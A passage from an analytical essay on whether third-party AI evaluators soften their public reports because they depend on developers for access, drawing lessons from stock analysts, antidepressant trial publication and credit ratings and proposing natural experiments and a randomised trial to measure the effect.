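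The two reforms came less than three years apart, with a stock-market crash in between, so simply comparing analysts before and after can't show that either reform caused the change. But the settlement bound only ten banks, so their forecasts can be compared with those at similar banks. If forecasts had become more sober at the ten banks but not at the others, the crash would be a poor explanation.

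### Antidepressant trials in two versions

Medicine provided a second record on a much larger scale. A drug company that wants to sell a drug in the United States registers its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the results whether or not a journal publishes them. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that this record is better than the journals because it includes every trial the company registered in support of its application, and because the review process leaves less room for changing the analysis afterwards.

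For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched the journals for the same trials.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
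|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%. In the FDA's files, the figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. Most of the distortion came from unpublished trials, but 11 articles presented a disappointing result as a success.

The two kinds of distortion affected the drugs' apparent benefit separately. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that two-thirds of bupropion trials went unpublished, while every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) reached a journal. Fluoxetine's benefit was still 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, so that difference must have come from how the articles reported their results. The largest gap was 41%, for nefazodone, so the journals had exaggerated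 the drugs' benefits but not invented them.

The comparison doesn't show who was to blame, since a company may never have submitted a disappointing trial or a journal may have rejected it as dull. The companies were also mostly reporting on their own drugs, so the closest parallel in AI is a developer's account of its own testing, not a report by an outside evaluator with a relationship to protect. But the method would work just as well on an outside evaluator's private and public reports, and a file like the FDA's would also reveal assessments that never led to a public report.

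Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for newer antidepressants. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in agreement with the FDA's conclusion, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. In the earlier study, they had done so for only 3 of the 36 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, so reporting had improved considerably. The remaining bias fairly clearly favors positive trials, but its size is very uncertain with only 30 trials. The odds of such agreement were 35 times as high for positive trials as for negative ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 693.

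### A rating agency's model and its ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks created many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), pools of loans or bonds divided into slices called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first and usually carries the top rating, AAA. The larger this tranche, the more money the bank could make, and the bank paid the rating agency that decided how large it could be.

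The agency had its own mathematical model for calculating how much of a CDO deserved a AAA rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the model's results with the ratings the agency issued on 916 CDOs. An earlier version of the paper, covering 1997 to 2007, reported that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as a fund manager with an excellent record that the formula ignores. Griffin and Tang tested likely reasons and found that they explained little of the adjustments. Instead, agencies added more AAA when the model allowed less. The pollution readings just below the legal limit show the same kind of pattern, since in both cases somebody seems to have started from the answer the client needed and worked backwards. The CDOs with the largest adjustments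 later suffered the most severe downgrades, which supported the model.

Even this doesn't prove that the agency feared losing customers, because a bank could have asked several agencies for a rating and used only the most favorable, a practice called rating shopping. The published ratings would then be too generous even if every agency were sincere. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tested this explanation against the alternative that agencies inflated their ratings to keep up with each other. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA. If shopping were the only cause, they should have been safer, because two agencies had sincerely approved them. Agencies also adjusted their models' results upward when their competitor had more lenient assumptions, which is hard to explain unless they were responding to the competition.

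AI developers can also shop for lenient evaluators. To distinguish this from self-censorship, an investigator would need a similar test in which the two explanations predict different outcomes. If models passed by two evaluators the developer favoured went on to cause more trouble than models passed by only one, it would be unlikely that both evaluators had judged sincerely.

Duflo and colleagues mention two more studies that helped to isolate the motive for softened ratings. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team, which monitored CDOs after their sale, judged them more accurately than the team that rated them for paying customers, and that the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider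 when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose. A difference in style between the agencies would not by itself explain why the gap grew with the money at stake.

### What AI evaluation has and what it lacks

These studies used four methods to rule out innocent explanations. Random assignment rules out the possibility that lenient auditors simply happened to be matched with clean plants. A rule change that affects only some people can do the same, though less conclusively, as long as nothing else happened to one group at the same time. A compulsory second record reveals the reports that nobody published. An internal estimate settles most doubts about skill, because the people who published the milder judgement, or their own model, had already produced the harsher one.

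| Ingredient | Where it worked | What AI evaluation has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Gujarat's auditors | Nothing comparable | Evaluators whom the developer did not choose |
| A rule change that affects some and not others | Stock analysts | Terms that differ between evaluators, as in Anthropic's tiers | A change that the developer did not decide case by case |
| A compulsory second record | Antidepressant trials | Private reports, which developers hold | A duty to file them with somebody else, and a list of the assessments that began |
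| An internal estimate beside the public one | Credit ratings and analysts' emails | Drafts, notes and the alternative figures that METR publishes | Any right for outsiders to see the unpublished ones |

AI evaluation is closest to having the last two. Evaluators already write private reports and drafts, so an independent person would only need permission to read them. Random assignment would require developers to give up choosing their evaluators, which none has offered to do. Gujarat's plants didn't volunteer either, but the regulator had the authority to impose it.

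The studies also had more data than AI evaluation can offer. Duflo and colleagues analysed more than 13,000 pollution readings, all in standard units, which someone else could check by measuring again, and Chen and Matsumoto had 20,000 recommendations. METR, by comparison, has 23 reports, all in prose.

The antidepressant research, an encouraging exception, needed only 74 trials because it compared each trial with its own FDA record instead of comparing one group of companies with another. This cancelled out differences between drugs, patients and methods, and the contrast between positive and negative trials was large. An investigator who could read the private version of every METR report, and set aside the developers' redactions, could likewise learn more from those 23 pairs than from several hundred published reports whose private versions no outsider had seen.

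## Which natural experiments could still give credible evidence

Nobody assigns evaluators to AI developers at random, so investigators have to rely on natural experiments. These are events or rules, not arranged by the researcher, that change how much an evaluator depends on a developer for some reports but not for comparable ones. Regulation Fair Disclosure provided one for studying stock analysts. AI evaluation has at least seven candidates, ranked here by how well each could distinguish self-censorship from innocent explanations using the reports likely to exist by 2028.

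| Candidate | What changes | What stays the same | Cases so far | Main threat | When data would exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private and public versions of one report | Who reads it | Evaluator, model and most of the evidence | Five METR reports with a known private version | The evaluator may have softened the private version too | Now, if someone releases the private versions |
| 2. One evaluator with and without approval rights | Whether the developer can block the report | Evaluator | About nine METR reports | The two sets of reports cover different work | Now for the public versions |
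| 3. New and established partners of Anthropic | Publication terms | Developer and period | Four evaluators | Anthropic decides who gets which terms | During 2027 |
| 4. Release of a model | Whether the evaluator needs permission to test it | Evaluator and model | 12 METR evaluations | The evaluator still wants to test the next model | Now, with more from about August 2027 |
| 5. Audit laws | Whether developers must admit an evaluator | Developers and some evaluators | A handful of developers | The laws cover all the large developers at once | From 2028 |
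| 6. The UK institute's lapse in access | Access to unreleased models | Evaluator | One lapse | Evidence and dependence changed together | During 2027 |
| 7. The dismissals at OpenAI | How risky candour seems | Developer and evaluators | One event | Other events in the same weeks | During 2027 |

### Private and public versions of one report

Comparing the public and private versions of a report ranks first because it removes the differences between models and evaluators that spoil most other comparisons, and because several other candidates work much better when combined with it. It isn't strictly a natural experiment, since no outside event changes the evaluator's dependence. At least five of METR's public reports had separate private versions: those on GPT-5, the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring system and the speed of Anthropic's research, and the Frontier Risk Report, which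 had four private versions.

After setting aside redactions and agreed limits on scope, the investigator is left with the findings that the evaluator itself chose to omit from the public version or soften. Suppose there are 20 such findings, and 15 are unfavourable to the developer. If half of all the findings in the private report were unfavourable, at least 15 of the 20 would be unfavourable by chance about 2% of the time. If 70% were unfavourable, this would happen about 42% of the time. A clearly higher share of unfavourable findings among the 20 than in the private report as a whole would count as evidence of self-censorship if the evaluator had recorded no doubts about the evidence for them, while a similar share would count against it.

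The private report may itself be softened, since the company that reads it also decides on future access. If P is its severity, the softening in the public report is

R(0, e) − R(1, e) = [R(0, e) − P] + [P − R(1, e)].

An investigator can observe only the gap between the private and public versions of an evaluation. This gap understates the softening if the evaluator was already being gentle in private. It can also overstate the softening, because an evaluator may list every conceivable worry in private so that the developer will look into them. A private version may not record what the evaluator thought before the developer replied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes revisions to both Anthropic's report and METR's review during the process. The earliest version is therefore the most useful. For the Hugging Face incident, METR wrote at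 least two private reports before the final one.

Evaluators and developers hold these documents, and outsiders have three legal routes to them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It also planned to subpoena third-party organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The request plausibly covers the private Hugging Face report but may not cover the study of Anthropic's research speed. If the third parties include evaluators, the FTC could obtain their drafts and notes too.

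The public might still see none of the documents that the FTC obtains by compulsion. Federal law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, although a lawsuit could quote them and a committee of Congress could ask for them. Congress could also act directly, and Mowshowitz suggests that it subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report of about 100 pages on the company's research speed. Freedom-of-information laws cover CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not METR, Anthropic or OpenAI, which aren't public bodies. Even then, both the US and the UK exempt confidential commercial information, which would make up most of a private report.

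Legal compulsion would also produce a skewed sample, because investigators ask for documents where something has gone wrong. Evaluators who know that the FTC may read their private reports will write them more carefully, so private reports from before October 2026 are better evidence than later ones. At least three of the five known cases date from before then. The quickest route is probably for a developer and an evaluator to voluntarily let a few outsiders score both versions under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores.

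### One evaluator with and without approval rights

Under the terms described so far, developers could have blocked five of METR's reports: the evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports published in May and October 2026. Developers could redact information from four others but apparently could not stop their publication. Those four covered the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring, Anthropic's research speed and the industry as a whole.

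A permutation test on the nine reports could give a one-sided p-value below 1%, since there are 126 ways to choose four reports out of nine, but it assumes that any of the nine could have been written on either set of terms. The five that developers could block are all evaluations of a model or reviews of a document, while the other four are investigations of what was happening inside companies. If the investigations are harsher, that may be because METR saw more, rather than because developers couldn't block them.

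The comparison is also limited to testing whether evaluators respond to a developer's power over publication. It can't isolate the effect of fear of losing access, which was present under both sets of terms because METR wanted to work with OpenAI again whether or not OpenAI could block the report. Finding no difference would therefore not show that evaluators are unafraid of losing access.

### A worked difference-in-differences

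The comparison is more convincing if the investigator also has the private versions. She can then measure the gap between private and public severity in each group and subtract one gap from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that blind scorers produce these averages:

| | Private report | Public report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has approval rights | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
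| Developer has no approval rights | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |

The estimate is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 points. Comparing only the public reports would have given 6.1 − 4.5 = 1.6, but the private reports without approval rights were also 0.5 points harsher, perhaps because the models were more dangerous. Subtracting one gap from the other removes this difference, along with anything that makes every public report milder by the same amount, such as the omission of details that would help attackers.

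The 1.1-point estimate still includes the effect of developers' redactions. If restoring the passages they removed raised the public scores to 5.2 with approval rights and 6.3 without, the gaps left by the evaluator's own choices would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate would fall to 0.6. Even this may partly reflect something other than fear of losing access, because an evaluator may not bother to write a paragraph that it knows the developer will remove.

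The calculation relies on several assumptions, and the investigator can check most of them.

The main assumption, known as parallel trends, is that the gap would have been the same in both groups under the same terms. A researcher can check how the gap was changing before the terms changed. Suppose it averaged 1.8 in one half-year under approval rights and 1.2 in the next, for an overall average of 1.5. At that rate, it would have fallen to 0.6 in the following half-year even if the terms had stayed the same. The observed gap of 0.4 is only 0.2 below that trend, so most of the apparent effect disappears.

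If an evaluator's funding grows while its contract terms improve, the funding might also make it bolder. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its work with a developer whose terms did not change in that period would show whether it had become bolder for reasons other than the terms, but its terms with both of its main partners were changing.

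The private reports must also be equally frank in both groups, but they may not be, because a company that can't block the public report has more reason to argue over the private report behind it. Suppose that without approval rights, the evidence supported a severity of 7.6, but the evaluator reported 6.5 in private and 6.1 in public. With approval rights, the evidence supported 6.0, and the evaluator reported 6.0 in private and 4.5 in public. The public score is 1.5 points too low in both groups, but the difference-in-differences is 1.1 because the private score without approval rights was already 1.1 points too low. To rule this out, the scorers would have to rate a sample of the raw transcripts as well as the two reports.

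The gap can also shrink just because private scores fall. If an evaluator always tones down its findings by a quarter, a private score of 6 produces a gap of 1.5 and a private score of 1.6 produces a gap of 0.4, with no change in behaviour. The private scores in the example are 6.0 and 6.5, so this can't be the explanation here, but it could be in data where the later models were much safer. An evaluator that expects better terms next month may also save an awkward finding for its next report, which widens the earlier gap and narrows the later one. Leaving out the last few reports before the change partly fixes this, but with only nine reports it discards much of the data.

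Precision is the last problem. Assume that the gap varies between reports with a standard deviation of 1 point. With five reports in one group and four in the other, the standard error is

√(1/5 + 1/4) ≈ 0.67,

and the 95% confidence interval around 1.1 runs from about −0.5 to 2.7. Around 0.6, the estimate without redactions, it runs from −1.0 to 2.2. If METR opened every relevant file tomorrow, the investigator would probably still be unable to say whether approval rights made a difference on average. She would learn more from reading why each finding disappeared.

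### New and established partners of Anthropic

Anthropic sets different terms for different evaluators, which allows a comparison within one company and period. METR can publish without approval, while evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, cannot. But Anthropic sorted them by how well it knew and trusted them, and that trust may depend on how gently an evaluator has written in the past. METR and SecureBio also study different dangers, so simply comparing their reports would provide little evidence of self-censorship.

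A promotion would be more informative. If Anthropic moved SecureBio to a higher tier, an investigator could compare SecureBio's private-to-public gap before and after the move, using METR's gap over the same months to account for changes that affected everyone. If SecureBio's gap shrank after the promotion while METR's stayed level, that would be evidence of self-censorship in the lowest tier. If SecureBio's gap was just as small before the promotion, that would be evidence against it, particularly if SecureBio had published something Anthropic plainly disliked while the decision was pending.

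The timing of a promotion could create a false result through regression to the mean. Suppose an evaluator's reports on comparable models average 5 for severity but vary by chance, and Anthropic promotes it after one that scores 3. The next report should score about 5 even if the promotion changed nothing, and a critic would take the increase as evidence that the evaluator had been censoring itself before the promotion. Anthropic could prevent this by setting the time of the decision in advance, for instance after three reports, whatever they contain.

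Data should accumulate during 2027, at a rate that depends on how often embedded evaluators report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. At that pace, each evaluator would publish four reports in its first year. That is enough to describe an evaluator's habits, but with only four evaluators, there would be too few reports for a firm statistical conclusion.

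### Release as the end of dependence for one model

Once a developer has released a model, an evaluator can write about it again without permission. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and the developer can't take it back. METR has published 12 evaluations of models in partnership with their developers, and all of those models have since been released. Fewer of its partners' models have open weights. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing the risks of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, but this was advice on OpenAI's tests, not a full evaluation.

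A harsher second report, based on the same transcripts or on new tests with the original tools and budget, would count for self-censorship. An unchanged one would say very little, because the evaluator still wants early access to the next model. Suppose that dependence softens a report by 1.5 points, and that a fifth of the fear behind this concerns the present model while the rest concerns future ones. Release would then reduce the softening by only 0.3 points. If the change between the two reports varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting this would require

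(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.3² ≈ 87

models with two reports each.

Confidentiality terms may expire on a set date that nobody can change in response to a finding. Under OpenAI's published contract language, restrictions on information other than trade secrets expire after two years. If METR's agreement for GPT-5 had the same clause, then from around August 2027 METR could publish most of what it left out of its report on that model. The equivalent date for GPT-5.6 Sol would be in mid-2028. METR could still stay silent to protect its relationship with OpenAI, but if it published the missing material, readers could judge whether the cuts had mattered.

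### Audit laws

Laws that require outside evaluation seem the most promising source of variation, because legislatures, unlike developers, do not decide case by case. But most of these laws change less for evaluators than their titles suggest.

In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, but a signatory can still replace an evaluator it dislikes. The European Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect in August 2026 for every developer at once, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and the developers' promises of embedded evaluation. A before-and-after comparison therefore could not separate the effects of the three.

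New York's law on frontier AI takes effect in January 2027. Kalkar and colleagues do not include it in their list of American laws and bills on independent verification, which runs to October 2026. An investigator should therefore read the law's final text before assuming that it gives evaluators any new protection.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. From 1 January 2028 it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits as concerning catastrophic risk assessments, but the clause that Charnock and colleagues quote requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section." An auditor could therefore frankly report that a company had followed its own published safety framework without saying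 whether its models were dangerous. It would be a mistake to code such a report as a reassuring verdict about a model.

The Illinois law could still help to identify why evaluators soften their reports. METR has said it worried that a frank account of the Hugging Face incident might deter developers from inviting outsiders at all. Once the law requires annual audits, that worry should weaken for the matters they cover. Evaluators should still fear losing the contract to a milder competitor, because the developer still hires the auditor. If the gap between what evaluators say privately and publicly shrank after 2028 only on matters the audit covers, they had probably been softening their reports for fear of deterring invitations. If the gap stayed the same, either that fear had never mattered much or the fear of replacement mattered more.

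The $500 million threshold is poorly suited to a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a legal cut-off with cases just below it. The design needs many companies near the threshold, and frontier AI has a handful at most. With enough companies the comparison would be sound, because one with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, except that the law applies to only one of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn many times the threshold, so including them would mean guessing how they would behave if they were much smaller.

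Suppose three developers were just above the revenue threshold and three were just below it. Detecting a one-point difference in severity takes about 63 independent reports on each side, which would take 21 years at one audit summary per developer per year. Developers below the threshold would not have to publish anything, and those that invited an evaluator anyway would be an unusual group. A developer near the threshold could also delay some revenue to stay under it.

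California's two laws are more useful for the records they create than for any variation an investigator could study. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as independent verifiers, under a scheme due by 2028, but doesn't require developers to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. An investigator could use the register to count auditors, but not the assessments they began and abandoned, unless the state also collected that information. Connecticut's pilot scheme can approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes gains some support for its defence in civil cases, which gives companies a further reason to look for a lenient verifier.

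The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill now before Congress, would require organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess the largest developers every six months. That would double the supply of data compared with Illinois. Assigning auditors to developers would help an investigator more than any increase in the number of reports, but none of the state or congressional provisions that Kalkar and colleagues list does this.

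### A lapse in access and a round of dismissals

The UK AI Security Institute seems to have lost access to new models in September 2026 for a reason unrelated to anything it had written. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold the models they launched on 22 September until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models again. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss.

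The institute's findings did not cause the lapse, so an investigator need not worry that a developer was punishing an unusually blunt evaluator. But the institute lost evidence along with its access, so its reports from those weeks can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of having less evidence. They could still help estimate the second effect. If the institute tested the public versions of models it had missed, and later examined the same models with deeper access, the difference would estimate how much an evaluator's verdict changes when it sees less. Critics who compare insiders with outsiders need to subtract that effect.

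The return of access offers a weaker test of self-censorship. An evaluator that has just learned how easily it can lose access might write more gently afterwards. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the institute would have learned to fear Washington more than it fears the developers, so it might soften its remarks about American policy and leave its findings about models unchanged.

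The October 2026 dismissals of three OpenAI safety researchers are the clearest shock to evaluators' fear, but they are the worst natural experiment because their effect depends on what evaluators believed about the case. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026), but most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. So evaluators plausibly now think candid contact with OpenAI's staff is riskier.

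METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 contains only one report on OpenAI since the dismissals, a study of its monitoring system published on 22 October and based on testing that finished in August. If METR and Redwood completed the private version before October, it predates the dismissals and the public version follows them. If the findings missing from the public version were unfavourable ones, the omission would need explaining. METR's March report on Anthropic's monitoring is a reasonable comparison, since it also covered three weeks of testing the same kind of system. With only one pair of versions for each company, the comparison can suggest a question to put to METR but can't answer it.

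A larger sample would not solve the problem of timing. In the same few weeks, evaluators were negotiating over who would control their publications, the White House announced an accord that mentioned independent evaluation, and the FTC sent its demands for documents. The dismissals may make evaluators more cautious, while the FTC's demands may make them more frank, since an evaluator that left something out might have to explain it to an investigator. If reports about OpenAI did not change, the two effects might have cancelled each other out. Reports about Anthropic can't serve as an unaffected comparison, because Anthropic announced its new publication tiers on 15 October.

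### A small trial that would do better

A deliberate experiment could avoid most of these difficulties, and it would not have to be as large as Gujarat's. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, but a trial on AI evaluators could give every evaluator the same payment and checks and vary only whether the developer can withdraw access.

Suppose six evaluators and four developers take part. Every evaluator works with every developer, and each of the 24 pairs completes two assessments over two years, for a total of 48. In half of the pairs, chosen at random, the developer guarantees the evaluator the same access for five years, whatever the evaluator publishes. In the other half, the developer remains free to end the relationship. The contracts are otherwise identical, and all of them let the developer redact narrow categories of information but give it no right to approve what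 is published. The draw can be arranged so that each evaluator receives guarantees from two developers and each developer gives them to three evaluators.

A common fund would pay the evaluators. According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing nonprofit AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select." The fund should also buy the computing time, because a developer can withdraw free credits. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in the Hugging Face investigation. At that rate, computing for 48 assessments would cost about $19 million, though routine ones would probably cost less.

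After each report, a separate team would carry out a back-check, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Its members should have no contract with any of the developers and should not know which pairs have guarantees. They would read the full private file, repeat a fifth of the tests, run some that the evaluator had planned and then dropped, and score the severity that the evidence supports. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar panel for disputed findings, which would take no part in the original evaluation and be paid from a reserve within the fund.

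In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment, so that Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. Keeping the questions secret would stop a developer from preparing a model for the repeated tests. But some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, and the model was small enough to run on a single chip, so the method isn't ready for the largest models.

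The outcome is the back-check score minus the published score. If a pair's two outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance of a pair's average is 1.2/2 = 0.6. The number of pairs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 / 1² ≈ 9.4.

A correction for the small sample raises this to about 11 pairs per group, or 44 assessments. The full 48 would give about an 85% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of half a point would take about 76 pairs and 152 assessments, which is probably beyond the field's present capacity. The standard deviation is a guess, so the organisers should estimate it from a pilot before setting the trial's size.

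The trial would also avoid the limits that weaken comparisons between a few evaluators. The balancing rules allow 1,860 ways to draw the guarantees, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/1,860, compared with 1/20 when three of six evaluators have guaranteed access. With six evaluators doing eight assessments each, every evaluator would have to complete four a year. That is about a third of METR's recent output, but may be too much for a small firm.

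If the outcome were a point higher on average without the guarantee, dependence would be the cause, because the lottery decided nothing else. A result of zero would rule out average softening of more than about 0.7 points in the trial, but trial conditions would make the result smaller than in ordinary practice. Developers who know researchers are watching may be slow to punish anyone, and evaluators who know about the back-checks may soften less whether or not they have a guarantee. An evaluator with guaranteed access to OpenAI may also hesitate to publish a harsh report on it if Anthropic, which can still withdraw access, will read the report too. Giving each evaluator the same status with all four developers would remove that problem, but the lottery would then choose among six evaluators instead of 24 evaluator-developer pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/20 again.
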